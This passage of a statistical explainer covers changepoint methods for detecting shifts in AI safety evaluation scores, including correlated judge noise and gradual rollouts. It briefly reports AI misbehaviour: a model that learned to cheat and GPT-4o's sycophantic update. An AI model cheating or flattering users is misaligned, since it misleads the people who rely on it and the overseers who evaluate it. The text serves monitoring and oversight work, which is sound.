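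For J series and T runs, the computation in each round grows as JT² + J²T. A suite of twenty evaluations needs very little, even with several years of daily runs. For longer records, Fan and Mackey split each series into blocks of 50 points, so the computation grows in proportion to T. Their largest analysis, of 125 series with 40,217 points each, took two hours.

The probability that a series broke at a given date is the share of sampled patterns in which it breaks then. The evidence often cannot separate neighbouring dates, so the probability of a single break may be spread over several of them. If a break has a 30% probability of falling at each of three consecutive runs, no single date passes 50%, although there is a 90% probability that it falls at one of the three. Adding the probabilities over a short window avoids missing it.

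A second routine searches for the single most probable pattern, which is easier to report but doesn't show the uncertainty. Choosing the most probable date for each break separately isn't a safe substitute, because it can put the second break before the first, as Solari shows with a constructed example.

### Learning the prior from the data

Fan and Mackey estimate the prior on q from the data being analysed, so the user doesn't have to choose it. They fix the grid of possible values and estimate a weight for each. The method starts with default weights, samples some patterns, and counts the dates at which no series broke, one series broke, two broke and so on. It then finds the weights that best fit those counts and samples again with them. The same loop adjusts the prior on the levels. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes.

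The test used 100 datasets generated from the model itself, each with nine series of 100 points. On 10% of dates, each series had a two-in-nine chance of breaking, so a dataset had about twenty breaks on average. The error in the next table is the number of series-and-date combinations that the most probable pattern of breaks got wrong. A break placed one date too early counts as two errors.

| Method | Average changepoint error |
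|---|---|
| BASIC with the learned prior | 10.1 |
| BASIC with the true prior | 10.3 |
| Each series analysed separately | 12.6 |
| BASIC with a badly wrong prior, not updated | 14.9 |

The learned prior did as well as the true one, and separate analysis made 25% more errors. The last row shows that pooling with a bad prior did worse than not pooling. That prior made breaks possible on 80% of dates instead of 10%, but it also overstated the noise variance tenfold, so the break rates may not be the only cause.

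A second simulation used 50 artificial tumour samples from a program written by other researchers, so the data did not come from BASIC's own assumptions. BASIC missed three abnormal stretches of DNA and split one series where it should not have. A standard method that analyses each sample separately also missed three, and it reported two that did not exist. Pooling helped more with locating changes than with detecting them, because the separate analyses often put the same boundary at slightly different places in different samples. In a safety suite, dating breaks more accurately would help a developer match each one to the right update.

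### Cancer cells and share prices

Fan and Mackey applied BASIC to DNA readings from 60 cancer cell lines. Nobody knows all the true breaks in such data, so they used the 59 lines that laboratories had measured at least twice and checked whether a break found in one measurement appeared at exactly the same place in another. BASIC found more of these repeatable breaks than separate analysis did, and they made up a larger share of its detections. Another pooled method, cghseg, found fewer repeatable breaks than BASIC but with a higher share. The share was not high for any method, partly because equipment drift produced false breaks.

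The stock-market application is closer to monitoring a suite, because the columns are dates and outside events can cause the breaks. Fan and Mackey looked for changes in volatility, the size of the typical daily movement, in the daily returns of 401 American companies from 2000 to 2009. The fifteen dates with the highest average q included 17 September 2001, when the markets reopened after the attacks on the World Trade Center, and 15 September 2008, when the bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy.

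Matching dates to events in hindsight is weak evidence, since in a turbulent decade almost any date has some event near it. A smaller break, dated by BASIC to 14 October 2004, is more convincing. It affected seven of the 401 companies, six of them insurers, and on that day the insurer AIG disclosed its part in an illegal scheme to divide up the market. BASIC had no information about the companies' industries, so chance is unlikely to have produced a group made up almost entirely of insurers. The example also shows that the learned prior can allow a change in under 2% of the series.

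### Too few updates to learn from

The stock-market record has 2,514 days and many shared breaks, while a suite with twenty runs has nineteen possible break dates and perhaps one or two updates among them. This shortage of dates is BASIC's main weakness for safety evaluations, because the model estimates how often breaks occur and how many series they affect by counting dates. Two dates with breaks out of nineteen are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 33%.

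The spread is even harder to learn. Suppose the record contains one update, which clearly broke five of the twenty series. The best-fitting prior then puts a weight of about 1/19 on q = 0.25 and the rest on q = 0. If the next update affects a single evaluation, that evaluation needs a Bayes factor of about 17,000 to reach even odds, only because the one earlier update was broader.

The opposite failure, which is worse, occurs when none of the sampled patterns contains a break. The best-fitting prior then puts all its weight on q = 0. This makes a break impossible under the prior, and no later evidence can change that unless someone resets the weights.

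One way to soften this is to average over many possible priors instead of choosing the best-fitting one. *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* (2010) compares the two approaches on a related task, choosing which variables help to predict ozone levels. One variable had a 54% probability of mattering with an estimated prior, 42% with an averaged one, and 83% with no correction for the number of variables examined. The choice can therefore change a conclusion, although averaging cannot add information that a short record lacks.

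Information from outside the record can help set the prior. *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times* (Li, Lund and Hewaarachchi, 2015) uses it for temperature records. Weather stations move or change their instruments only about six times a century, and station logs list some of those dates. Li and colleagues set their prior by hand so that a break was about five times as likely in a month with a logged change as in a month without one.

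They also analysed the daily highs and lows of one station together. Climatologists advised them that a station move tends to shift both series, and the prior reflects this. In an unlogged month, the lows have about a 0.3% chance of breaking, but this rises to 60% if the highs break. The Bayes factor needed for a break in the lows therefore falls from about 335 to 0.67, a larger drop than the one from 49 to 1.5.

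A developer could do something similar for a safety suite. As a worked example, take the earlier guesses of a 30% chance that a release shifts the suite and a 0.24% chance of an unannounced change on any other day. Suppose that two thirds of the changes are narrow, with q = 0.05, and one third are broad, with q = 0.4. A suite of twenty evaluations then has these thresholds for even odds:

| What is known about the other series | Bayes factor needed on a release date | Bayes factor needed on another date |
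|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 2,500 |
| One of them broke | 2 | 2 |
| None of the other nineteen broke | 200 | 33,000 |

Once one series has clearly broken, the release log no longer matters, because the only remaining question is how widely the change spread. The log matters most when the change is in a single evaluation. The guesses behind the table are rough, so a developer should repeat the analysis with several sets of guesses and distrust any conclusion that depends on one set. Counts from the developer's own past updates would give better weights.

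A correct prior gives reliable probabilities only if the rest of the model is also correct. In Solari's simulations with normally distributed data, the stated probabilities of a break differed from the observed frequencies by less than one percentage point on average. Real evaluation scores will not fit the model's assumptions as closely. A developer can check how reliable the probabilities remain by simulating suites with realistic noise and counting how often a break assigned a 90% probability actually occurred.

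### Grouping series by their latest break

A penalised-cost method finds breaks without using probabilities. It measures how badly each way of dividing a series into segments fits the scores, adds a fixed penalty for every segment, and chooses the division with the lowest total. *Most recent changepoint detection in Panel data* (Bardwell, Eckley and colleagues, 2017) uses this approach to find only the latest break in each series. A safety team can use that break to separate runs that describe the current model from those that describe an older version.

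When the break is a change in the average score, the cost of a segment is the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean, divided by the noise variance:

cost = sum over the runs in the segment of (score − segment mean)² ÷ σ²

Let F(r) be the lowest possible total for runs 1 to r, including a penalty β for each segment. The cost of having the latest break after run r, in a record of n runs, is then

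G(r) = F(r) + cost(runs r + 1 to n) + β

G(0) covers the case with no break and is the cost of the whole record as one segment. F(r) already accounts for the best arrangement of earlier breaks. Each series' G values are computed from that series alone.

The second step pools the series. It chooses K dates for the whole suite and assigns each series to the date that gives it the lowest G, so that the total across all series is as low as possible. "No break" counts as one of the possible dates. This is the K-median problem from operations research, in which a company opens K warehouses and serves each customer from the cheapest one. Solving it exactly can take too long, so Bardwell and colleagues start with one set of dates and swap dates in and out until no swap lowers the total.

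To choose K, they add a penalty of N log₂ K + K log₂ n for N series. The first term is the number of bits needed to record which date each series belongs to, and the second is the number needed to record the dates. The table below shows the G values for the four dates that matter in an invented example with four evaluations and twenty runs.

| Evaluation | No break | After run 10 | After run 11 | After run 15 |
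|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber refusals | 30 | 22 | 21 | 28 |
| Biology refusals | 27 | 20 | 22 | 26 |
| Child safety | 20 | 21 | 22 | 24 |
| Sabotage | 31 | 29 | 28 | 19 |

Analysing each series separately would place breaks at run 11 for cyber refusals, run 10 for biology refusals and run 15 for sabotage, with no break for child safety. The total is 80, but a penalty of 25.3 for four dates raises it to 105.3. The best single date, run 10, gives 92 + 4.3 = 96.3. The best pair, runs 10 and 15, gives the lowest total, 82 + 12.6 = 94.6. The cyber break therefore moves from run 11 to run 10, the same run as the biology break.

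The method also assigns child safety to run 10, although that series fits slightly better with no break. A separate "no break" group would lower the fit cost by only 1 and raise the penalty by 6.7. In a suite where most evaluations had not changed, that group would lower the fit cost by much more than the penalty it added. But the method can still assign a borderline series to a shared date with very little evidence from that series, and unlike BASIC, it gives no probability to show how uncertain the assignment is.

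Release dates can enter a penalised-cost method through the penalty. *Pi-Change* (Jacobs and Chen, 2026) analyses one series at a time, keeping the usual penalty at times when a break is expected and raising it smoothly elsewhere. Jacobs and Chen tested it on simulated week-long records of people's movements, where the breaks to be found were the times of falling asleep and waking. In the hardest setting, the usual constant penalty produced 3.4 detections per record that were nowhere near a true change. *Pi-Change* produced 0.003 with accurate expected times and 0.15 when those times were one to two hours wrong. As with unequal thresholds, raising the penalty away from release dates makes silent updates harder to find.

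### How well grouping works, and when it fails

Bardwell and colleagues simulated 100 series of 500 points. Each series had its latest break at one of K dates, with the same number of series at each date. This break shifted the mean by one standard deviation of a single observation unless stated otherwise, up in some series and down in others. A break counted as detected if its estimated date was within five points of the true date.

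| Setting | Separate analysis | Grouping by latest break |
|---|---|---|
| One common date | 73% | 98% |
| Five dates | 78% | 93% |
| Ten dates | 78% | 89% |
| Five dates, shift of 0.6 | 46% | 76% |
| Five dates, shift of 0.2 | 11% | 11% |
| Five dates, autocorrelation of 0.2 | 64% | 75% |
| Five dates, autocorrelation of 0.3 | 51% | 47% |
| Five dates, autocorrelation of 0.4 | 36% | 21% |

Grouping the series also dated the breaks more accurately. With one common date, the average error among detected breaks was 0.06 time points, compared with 1.46 when the series were analysed separately. Cho's double CUSUM detected 86% of the breaks with one common date but only 29% with ten dates, though Cho did not design it to find the latest break in each series.

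The advantage was largest for moderate shifts. When the shift was 0.2, each series contained too little evidence for grouping to help, and large shifts were easy to find without grouping. The simulation also favoured grouping, since every series changed and each group had at least ten members. If an update changes only two of the twenty evaluations in a suite, there is much less evidence to pool.

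The last rows of the table show a serious weakness in handling autocorrelation, where high scores tend to follow high scores and low scores tend to follow low ones. A few low scores in a row can then look like a new segment even though the model has not changed. A false break that comes after the real one is especially damaging here because it replaces the real one as the latest break. Grouping may have suffered more than the separate analysis partly because it used a lower penalty per break (1.5 × ln n instead of 2 × ln n). Bardwell and colleagues suggest that a higher penalty would help both methods.

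Evaluation scores could well have autocorrelated errors. Fresh answers from the same model have independent errors, but a hosted model might run on slightly different hardware for several days, or a judge model might grade a little more harshly for a week. With an autocorrelation of 0.4, the standard error of a comparison between ten runs and the next ten is about 1.4 times as large as the usual formula gives, so the z-score for a four-point fall would be about 2.8 instead of 3.9. BASIC also assumes that errors are independent from run to run, so its Bayes factors would be too large. A developer should measure the autocorrelation over a period without updates before relying on either method.

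Bardwell and colleagues divided 142 weekly series from a telephone network into five groups by the date of their most recent break. They forecast the next four weeks using only the data since each break, and the squared error was 3.8% lower than when estimating each series' breaks separately. The gain is small for so much pooling, though forecasting tests the break dates only indirectly. *BayesChange* (2025), an R package, takes grouping further by clustering series that share all their break dates, even if their levels differ.

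BASIC and the grouping method also assume that errors are independent across series. Bardwell and colleagues warn that ignoring dependence between series can produce false breaks wherever several series have the same unusual pattern of errors. If a judge model becomes harsher and lowers the scores on all twenty evaluations at once, either method could report a shared break even though the evaluated model has not changed.

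## What happens when the scores are correlated?

Scores in a suite can depend on each other in two ways. A model's behaviours may change together, as they did when Anthropic's model learned to cheat, and a shared prior such as BASIC's makes use of that. Errors in the scores may also be correlated within a run even when the model has not changed, for instance because the judge model happened to grade harshly. This is noise correlation, and most of the methods described so far assume it is absent.

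Noise correlation has to be measured separately from correlation between changes in behaviour, using repeated runs of one unchanged model. The correlation of about 0.95 between Kaplan's self-interest and oversight scores, for example, describes how two behaviours changed. Using it as a noise correlation would make a detector treat a joint fall in both scores as ordinary error.

### Where shared errors come from

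Errors in different scores coincide when something affects many answers in the same run. The judge model is the obvious candidate. Take two 200-item evaluations, each with a 90% refusal rate and a sampling error of 2.1 points. If the judge also varies in strictness, so that both scores move up or down together by a typical 1.4 points per run, then

noise correlation = shared variance ÷ (shared variance + separate variance) = 1.4² ÷ (1.4² + 2.1²) ≈ 0.3

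The correlation rises with evaluation size, because extra items reduce the sampling error but not the judge's error. With 2,000 items in each evaluation, the same 1.4 points of judge error would give a correlation of about 0.8.

Judge models grade safety differently. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judge models graded 141 replies to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Terms involving the choice of judge made up 73% of the variance, while prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%. In the paper's safety and ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. More data made the problem worse in an experiment on human preferences between chatbots. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the right value only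 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's estimate.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a changepoint model. A judge that is always two points harsher than another lowers every run's score by the same amount, so the difference cancels in a before-and-after comparison. Only run-to-run variation in a judge's strictness adds noise, and Messing compared different judges rather than tracking one judge over time. Averaging several judges would still help. If three judges varied independently by 1.4 points each, averaging their scores would reduce the correlation in the example from 0.3 to about 0.13.

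The servers that run a model can also affect every score at once. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) tested one model repeatedly on a physics task and found daily and weekly cycles that explained about 20% of the variability. If every evaluation in a suite followed such cycles to the same degree, they would produce a noise correlation of about 0.2. Nobody knows whether refusals follow such cycles. The paper suggests that providers may save resources when their servers are busy, but it did not test this. Running the suite at the same hour each day would remove the effect of the daily cycle.

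A fixed system prompt adds no noise, but one that contains the date or randomly chosen examples could shift every score in a run. Overlapping items correlate the sampling errors only if the suite reuses the answers. Two 200-item evaluations that count the same 60 answers have a noise correlation of 0.3. If each evaluation asks those 60 questions separately, the sampling errors are independent, and the evaluations share only the error from the choice of items.

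That second error affects claims about requests in general, and related items make it larger than it looks. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take account of how far related items deviate from the average in the same direction:

clustered SE² = usual SE² + (1/n²) × sum over related pairs of (score i − mean) × (score j − mean)

Each pair counts twice, once in each order. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, and 1.10 on another reading test. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates clustered standard errors from item-level results.

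Paraphrases need the same care, so Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. The retrained model described earlier had 11 harmful flips and 3 harmless ones, for which McNemar's test gave a p-value of 2.9%. If the 11 were six paraphrases of one request and five of another, while the 3 came from separate requests, then two requests got worse and three got better, which is no evidence of a general decline.

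### Twenty scores worth three

Take the earlier test that adds 20 z-scores, divides by √20 and raises an alarm above 2.33. If every pair of scores has a noise correlation of ρ, then

variance of the sum = 20 × (1 + 19ρ)

At ρ = 0.3, the variance is 6.7 times its value under independence, so the combined z-score has a standard deviation of 2.6 instead of 1. It passes 2.33 by chance about 18% of the time, rather than the 1% the developer expects. Raising the threshold restores the 1% rate but makes real changes harder to detect. The last column below gives the detection rate after that correction, when all 20 evaluations are worse by one standard error.

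| Noise correlation | Variance of the sum, relative to independence | False alarms at a nominal 1% | Detection with a corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 5% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 9% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 18% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 24% | 17% |

A correlation of 0.05 would be very hard to notice between two series, yet it multiplies the false alarms by five. Adding evaluations hardly helps. At ρ = 0.3, the 20 scores carry as much information about a common shift as three independent ones, and an unlimited number would carry only as much as 3.3.

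Other ways of combining the scores are less affected by correlation. The sum of squares has a false-alarm rate of about 6% at ρ = 0.3 instead of 1%. The largest z-score has a false-alarm rate of at most 1% at any correlation, because each of the twenty scores has a 0.05% chance of causing a false alarm, and the chance that at least one does cannot exceed the sum. A developer who doesn't know how the noise is correlated can therefore still trust an alarm from the largest z-score, provided each score's standard error is right.

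Correlated noise also makes a break harder to date. Bhattacharjee, Banerjee and Michailidis (2019), in *Change Point Estimation in Panel Data with Temporal and Cross-sectional Dependence*, studied the simplest way to find a common break, which is to choose the date that minimizes the total squared error across all series. They proved that the error in the date can grow as the series become more dependent. In the example with 20 scores and ρ = 0.3, the scale of their bound is 6.7 times as large as with independent noise. The bound covers the worst case, and the error may grow much less when the break affects only a few scores.

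### Subtracting the shared error

Noise correlation can also make a shift easier to detect. Suppose cyber refusals have worsened by four standard errors and the other 19 evaluations have not changed. Those 19 scores help estimate the error they share with cyber refusals. At ρ = 0.3, the best prediction of that error is 0.89 times their average z-score. Subtracting the prediction from the cyber-refusal z-score lowers the standard deviation of its noise from 1 to 0.856 and leaves the shift unchanged.

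The average z-score for cyber refusals therefore rises from 4 to 4.67, a factor of 1.17, and the chance of passing the 3.29 threshold rises from 76% to 92%. At ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1.38. Achieving the same increases in z-score by adding runs would take 36% and 90% more runs, respectively.

The general rule uses the inverse of the noise correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of scores. For a known set of shifts, multiplying the shifts by the inverse gives the best weights for combining the z-scores. If all p scores are equally correlated, the square of the resulting average z-score is

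strength² = [sum of squared shifts − ρ × (sum of shifts)² ÷ (1 + (p − 1)ρ)] ÷ (1 − ρ)

The term after the minus sign is large when many evaluations shift in the same direction, because shared noise would produce the same pattern. The next table applies the formula to the four earlier examples. Each entry is the average z-score someone would get if they knew which evaluations shifted and by how much.

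| Shift in standard errors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 worse by 1 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Five worse by 2 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| One worse by 4 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Three worse by 2, two better by 2 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

Correlated noise makes only the dense change harder to detect. If the developer measures the correlation, sparse or mixed changes are easier to detect than they would be with independent noise.

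### Searching for the evaluations that shifted

In practice the developer does not know which scores have shifted. For this situation, Tveten, Eckley and Fearnhead (2021), in *Scalable changepoint and anomaly detection in cross-correlated data*, developed CAPA-CC, a method for detecting stretches of time in which some series leave their normal level and later return. A safety suite would instead need their version for permanent changes, which they tested less fully.

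For a given stretch, let z be the list of z-scores and R the noise correlation matrix. CAPA-CC measures how much better the data fit if the series in a subset J may have a new mean:

saving(J) = zᵀR⁻¹z − smallest value of (z − μ)ᵀR⁻¹(z − μ), where μ is zero outside J

If J contains one evaluation, the saving is the square of its z-score after the subtraction described above. Larger subsets always fit better, so the method applies a penalty for each series it includes. For 20 series and 100 runs, the default penalty is 15.2 for one series and 6.0 for each additional one, up to a maximum of 48.4. A single evaluation therefore needs an adjusted z-score of 3.9 to overcome the penalty. The maximum applies from seven series upwards, where the method treats the change as dense. This threshold is close to the boundary of 6.2 series in Liu, Gao and Samworth's theorem.

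An exact search has to try every subset of the series, about a million for 20 series and far too many for 100. Tveten and colleagues therefore use a simpler estimate of the new means and an algorithm that is fast when each series depends directly on only a few others. The approximate saving never exceeds the true saving, so it cannot add false alarms, though it may miss some changes.

In their main simulation, 100 series of 1,000 points contained three temporary changes, which affected 1, 10 and 30 series. They set the methods' thresholds to give about a 5% chance of a false alarm on correlated data without changes. The scores below measure how well each method separated normal points from abnormal ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

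| Dependence between series | CAPA-CC | Remove correlation first, then search | Ignore correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbours, moderate (0.5) | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Between neighbours, strong (0.9) | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| All pairs equal, 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| All pairs equal, 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The rows with equal correlations most resemble a suite with a single judge. In those rows, a method that ignores the correlation needed such a high threshold that it found almost nothing. CAPA-CC did well even though Tveten and colleagues deliberately gave it the wrong dependence structure. Removing the correlation first did slightly better, but that step mixes the series together, so the user can no longer tell which ones changed.

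With 100 equally correlated series, Tveten and colleagues saw almost no difference in power between methods when the correlation was below about 0.2. A developer with weakly correlated scores can therefore keep a simpler method, as long as they set its threshold using real repeat runs and not a formula that assumes independence.

Tveten and colleagues were surprised to find that allowing for correlation could reduce power when many series shifted by the same amount in the same direction. In some of these cases, the method that ignored correlation beat CAPA-CC even when CAPA-CC had the true correlations. This is mostly because correlated noise looks just like an equal shift in every score, as the first row of the previous table shows. CAPA-CC also tends to overestimate how many series have changed, and often reports a sparse change as dense. Tveten and colleagues suggest a second search that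 leaves out the dense option, which would be sensible before reporting that all 20 safety behaviours had got worse.

Tveten and colleagues built CAPA-CC to monitor an industrial pump. The pump's temperatures and pressures depended partly on what it was pumping, so they first removed the variation that could be predicted from the operating conditions. The five remaining series were still correlated, two of them at 0.89. Engineers had marked four periods of poor operation, and the researchers adjusted the penalty until CAPA-CC reported exactly four anomalous periods. Three fell within known faults. The fourth looked abnormal but matched no known fault. CAPA-CC missed one known fault, which was short and barely visible in the data.

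Three out of four is encouraging but weak evidence, because someone monitoring a new system would not know how many faults to ask for. The default penalty also had to rise elevenfold to account for trends and autocorrelation that the model left out. CAPA-CC's option to treat a single abnormal reading as an outlier would transfer well to a safety suite, where a judge might fail on one run. Without that option, CAPA-CC reported four more false faults in the pump data.

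### Turning the suite into one series

*High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection* (Wang and Samworth, 2016) combines the series before searching for a date. Its method, inspect, calculates a table of CUSUM values with a row for each series and a column for each candidate date. If there is one break, then without noise every row would have the same profile over time, multiplied by the size of that series' shift. Inspect finds the weights that best capture this common profile, with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, and runs an ordinary CUSUM on the weighted sum of the series. One version finds the weights from half of the runs and tests the other half, so that the same noise cannot both influence the weights and count as evidence.

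With independent noise, the best weights are proportional to the shifts. With correlated noise, Wang and Samworth multiply these weights by the inverse of the noise covariance matrix, which holds the variances as well as the correlations. If one of 20 evaluations has shifted and ρ is 0.3, that evaluation gets a weight of 1 and each of the others gets −0.047, which subtracts some of the noise they share. In simulations with 500 series, this correction brought the estimated weights closer to the best ones.

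In the four settings of the table above, the corrected version of inspect scored between 0.05 and 0.26. The comparison put inspect at a disadvantage because the changes were temporary, and inspect is designed to detect permanent ones. When Tveten and colleagues tested the methods on dating a single permanent break, inspect was much more competitive, especially when 10 of 100 series had changed.

For a suite that raises alarms run by run, Fellouris and Sokolov (2014), in *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection*, analysed versions of CUSUM that allow correlated series. If the developer knew which series would shift and by how much, the shortest possible delay would be roughly

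delay = ln(average run length) ÷ (strength² ÷ 2)

where the shifts are now in standard deviations of a single run. They proved that several rules need only a limited number of extra runs when the affected series are unknown, however rare the false alarms must be. The proof assumes that the developer knows the noise distribution and the size of the possible shifts.

If the evaluations run daily and the detector is set to allow one false alarm a year, a shift of one standard deviation in a single evaluation takes about 12 runs to detect with independent noise and 9 at ρ = 0.3. If all 20 evaluations shift by half a standard deviation, detection takes about 2 runs with independent noise and 16 at ρ = 0.3.

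### When the common factor is the regression

Economists often handle correlated series with a factor model, which splits each score into a part that it shares with the others and a part of its own:

score = loading × common factor + individual part

In a suite, a shared factor might be the judge's strictness that day, and an evaluation's loading would measure how strongly its scores respond to that factor. *Simultaneous multiple change-point and factor analysis for high-dimensional time series* (Barigozzi, Cho and Fryzlewicz, 2016) separates the part of each series driven by shared factors from the remainder, and searches both parts for changepoints. It looks for changes in how the series vary and correlate, not in their averages. In its simulations, separating the parts first made it easier to detect a change that affected only one of them. *High-dimensional time series segmentation via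 factor-adjusted vector autoregressive modelling* (2022) also uses a few factors to account for the strongest correlation, so that a simpler model can describe what remains.

A regression across many evaluations can be mistaken for a factor. Barigozzi and colleagues saw a similar problem in their simulations, where large breaks in the individual parts showed up as changes in the common part. They concluded that a prominent changepoint acts as a factor itself.

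The simplest factor adjustment subtracts the suite's average from every score. If an update makes all 20 evaluations worse by one standard error, the subtraction removes the decline completely. If only five evaluations get worse, by two standard errors each, the average falls by 0.5 standard errors. After the adjustment, those five appear worse by only 1.5, and the fifteen unchanged evaluations appear to have improved by 0.5, which a safety team could mistakenly report as a real improvement.

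Estimating the loadings from repeat runs of an unchanged model prevents the update from influencing the factor, but a fall along the factor after the update could still come from either the model or the judge. The developer should therefore test the adjusted scores for sparse changes and also track the suite's average as a separate series, with a threshold that allows for the correlation. At ρ = 0.3, every evaluation has to worsen by about 1.8 standard errors for a test of the average to detect the change 80% of the time, compared with 0.7 if the noise were independent.

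Negative controls, which are measurements that the change under study could not have affected, can separate the two explanations. *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2015) shows that researchers can use them to estimate hidden factors. Scores from an unchanged control model would serve as negative controls, and would also help if a judge's strictness changes permanently.

### How many repeat runs does the covariance need?

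All these corrections depend on knowing the noise covariance. Measuring the noise of even a single evaluation takes some effort. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that 20 training checkpoints gave an adequate estimate for 34 of 39 benchmarks. A covariance matrix for 20 evaluations contains 20 variances and 190 covariances, and an estimate from 20 or fewer repeat runs has no inverse.

With more runs, the inverse exists but may be inaccurate. If the noise is normally distributed, weights based on the estimated matrix achieve, on average, a fraction 1 − 19/n of the best possible strength², where n is the number of repeat runs. The false-alarm rate also rises if the developer treats the estimate as exact. The last column gives that rate for the sum of squares after removing the correlation, with a threshold meant to give 1%.

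| Repeat runs | Share of strength² kept | False alarms at a nominal 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37% | 80% |
| 50 | 62% | 36% |
| 100 | 81% | 10% |
| 200 | 90% | 4% |

Hotelling's T² distribution, which allows for the error in the matrix, gives the correct threshold. The lost strength is harder to recover. When a single evaluation has shifted, using a fully estimated matrix is better than ignoring the correlation only if there are more than about 71 repeat runs at ρ = 0.3, or about 40 at ρ = 0.5. A developer with 30 repeat runs would do better to leave the correlations out of the weights and use the runs to set the threshold.

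The developer needs far fewer runs if it assumes that all pairs of evaluations have the same noise correlation. With twenty repeat runs, the standard error is about 0.21 for a single correlation of 0.3, but about 0.08 for the average of all 190 correlations. If the assumption is right, the noise left after subtracting the other scores is within about 0.1% of its minimum even with an error of 0.08, so twenty runs give nearly the whole benefit.

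The assumption will often be too simple, because evaluations that share a judge probably have more correlated errors than those that don't. A block structure allows for this. With four judges and five evaluations for each, the developer could estimate one correlation within each group and a single correlation for all pairs in different groups, for a total of five numbers instead of 190. The developer should base the groups on how the suite works, because groupings inferred from 20 noisy runs may be due to chance.

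A developer who is unsure of the correlation structure can use shrinkage, which takes a weighted average of the estimated correlation matrix and a simple one. The simple matrix might, for example, give every pair of evaluations the suite's average correlation. If that average is 0.3 and two evaluations have a measured correlation of 0.7, equal weights would give 0.5. The mixture has an inverse as long as the simple matrix has one and gets a positive weight. The simple matrix should get less weight as the number of repeat runs grows.

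One failed run that scores zero on every evaluation can make the suite look highly correlated. Tveten and colleagues guard against this by estimating each series' spread from its median and the correlations from the ranks of the scores, so an extreme value has little effect.

The developer should also spread the repeat runs over several weeks and over the hours when the suite normally runs. Twenty runs in one afternoon would miss any noise that changes from day to day.

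A long record can supply some of the estimate without extra runs. Wang and Samworth suggest using differences between neighbouring runs, which cancel the model's own level unless a break falls between the runs. A year of daily runs gives 182 separate differences. But noise that lasts for days also partly cancels, because neighbouring runs share it. With an autocorrelation of 0.4 between neighbouring runs, the differences would understate the variance of a single run by 40%.

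## What if an update arrives gradually or reaches evaluations at different times?

The methods described so far mostly assume that a change happens between one run and the next and reaches every affected evaluation at once. Hosted models often change differently. A provider may move users to a new version over several days, send a small share of requests to faulty servers, or release several patches in quick succession. A suite can also take days to complete, so an update may arrive after half the evaluations have run.

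### How changes reached users at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the updated model as "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A suite run daily could have recorded a mixture of the old and new versions, then the new version, then a mixture of the patched new version and the old one, and by Wednesday the old version again, while a suite run weekly could have missed the episode.

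The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI suspects that together they caused the sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy specifically, so a better analysis of the scores would probably not have caught the problem.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an even messier pattern, in which three overlapping infrastructure bugs degraded Claude in 2025.

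| Fault | Start | Models | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August, worse from 29 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September |
| Corrupted text | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
| Errors in choosing the next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 |

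The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform, so testers on different platforms would have had different records of the same fault. Sonnet 4's quality on Anthropic's own platform may have changed five times in a month, getting worse three times and better twice. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

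Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, went through a similar series of changes in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists a lower default reasoning effort from 4 March to 7 April, a bug from 26 March to 10 April that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write briefly from 16 to 20 April. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, a condition that automated evaluations would rarely reproduce. None of the changes affected the API, so a suite run through the API would not have been affected.

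Sometimes an investigation finds no large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints about its coding agent and found only a combination of small problems. For example, some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug affected under 0.25% of sessions.

### A rollout as a mixture

If a share w of requests reaches the new version, then

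expected score = (1 − w) × old rate + w × new rate

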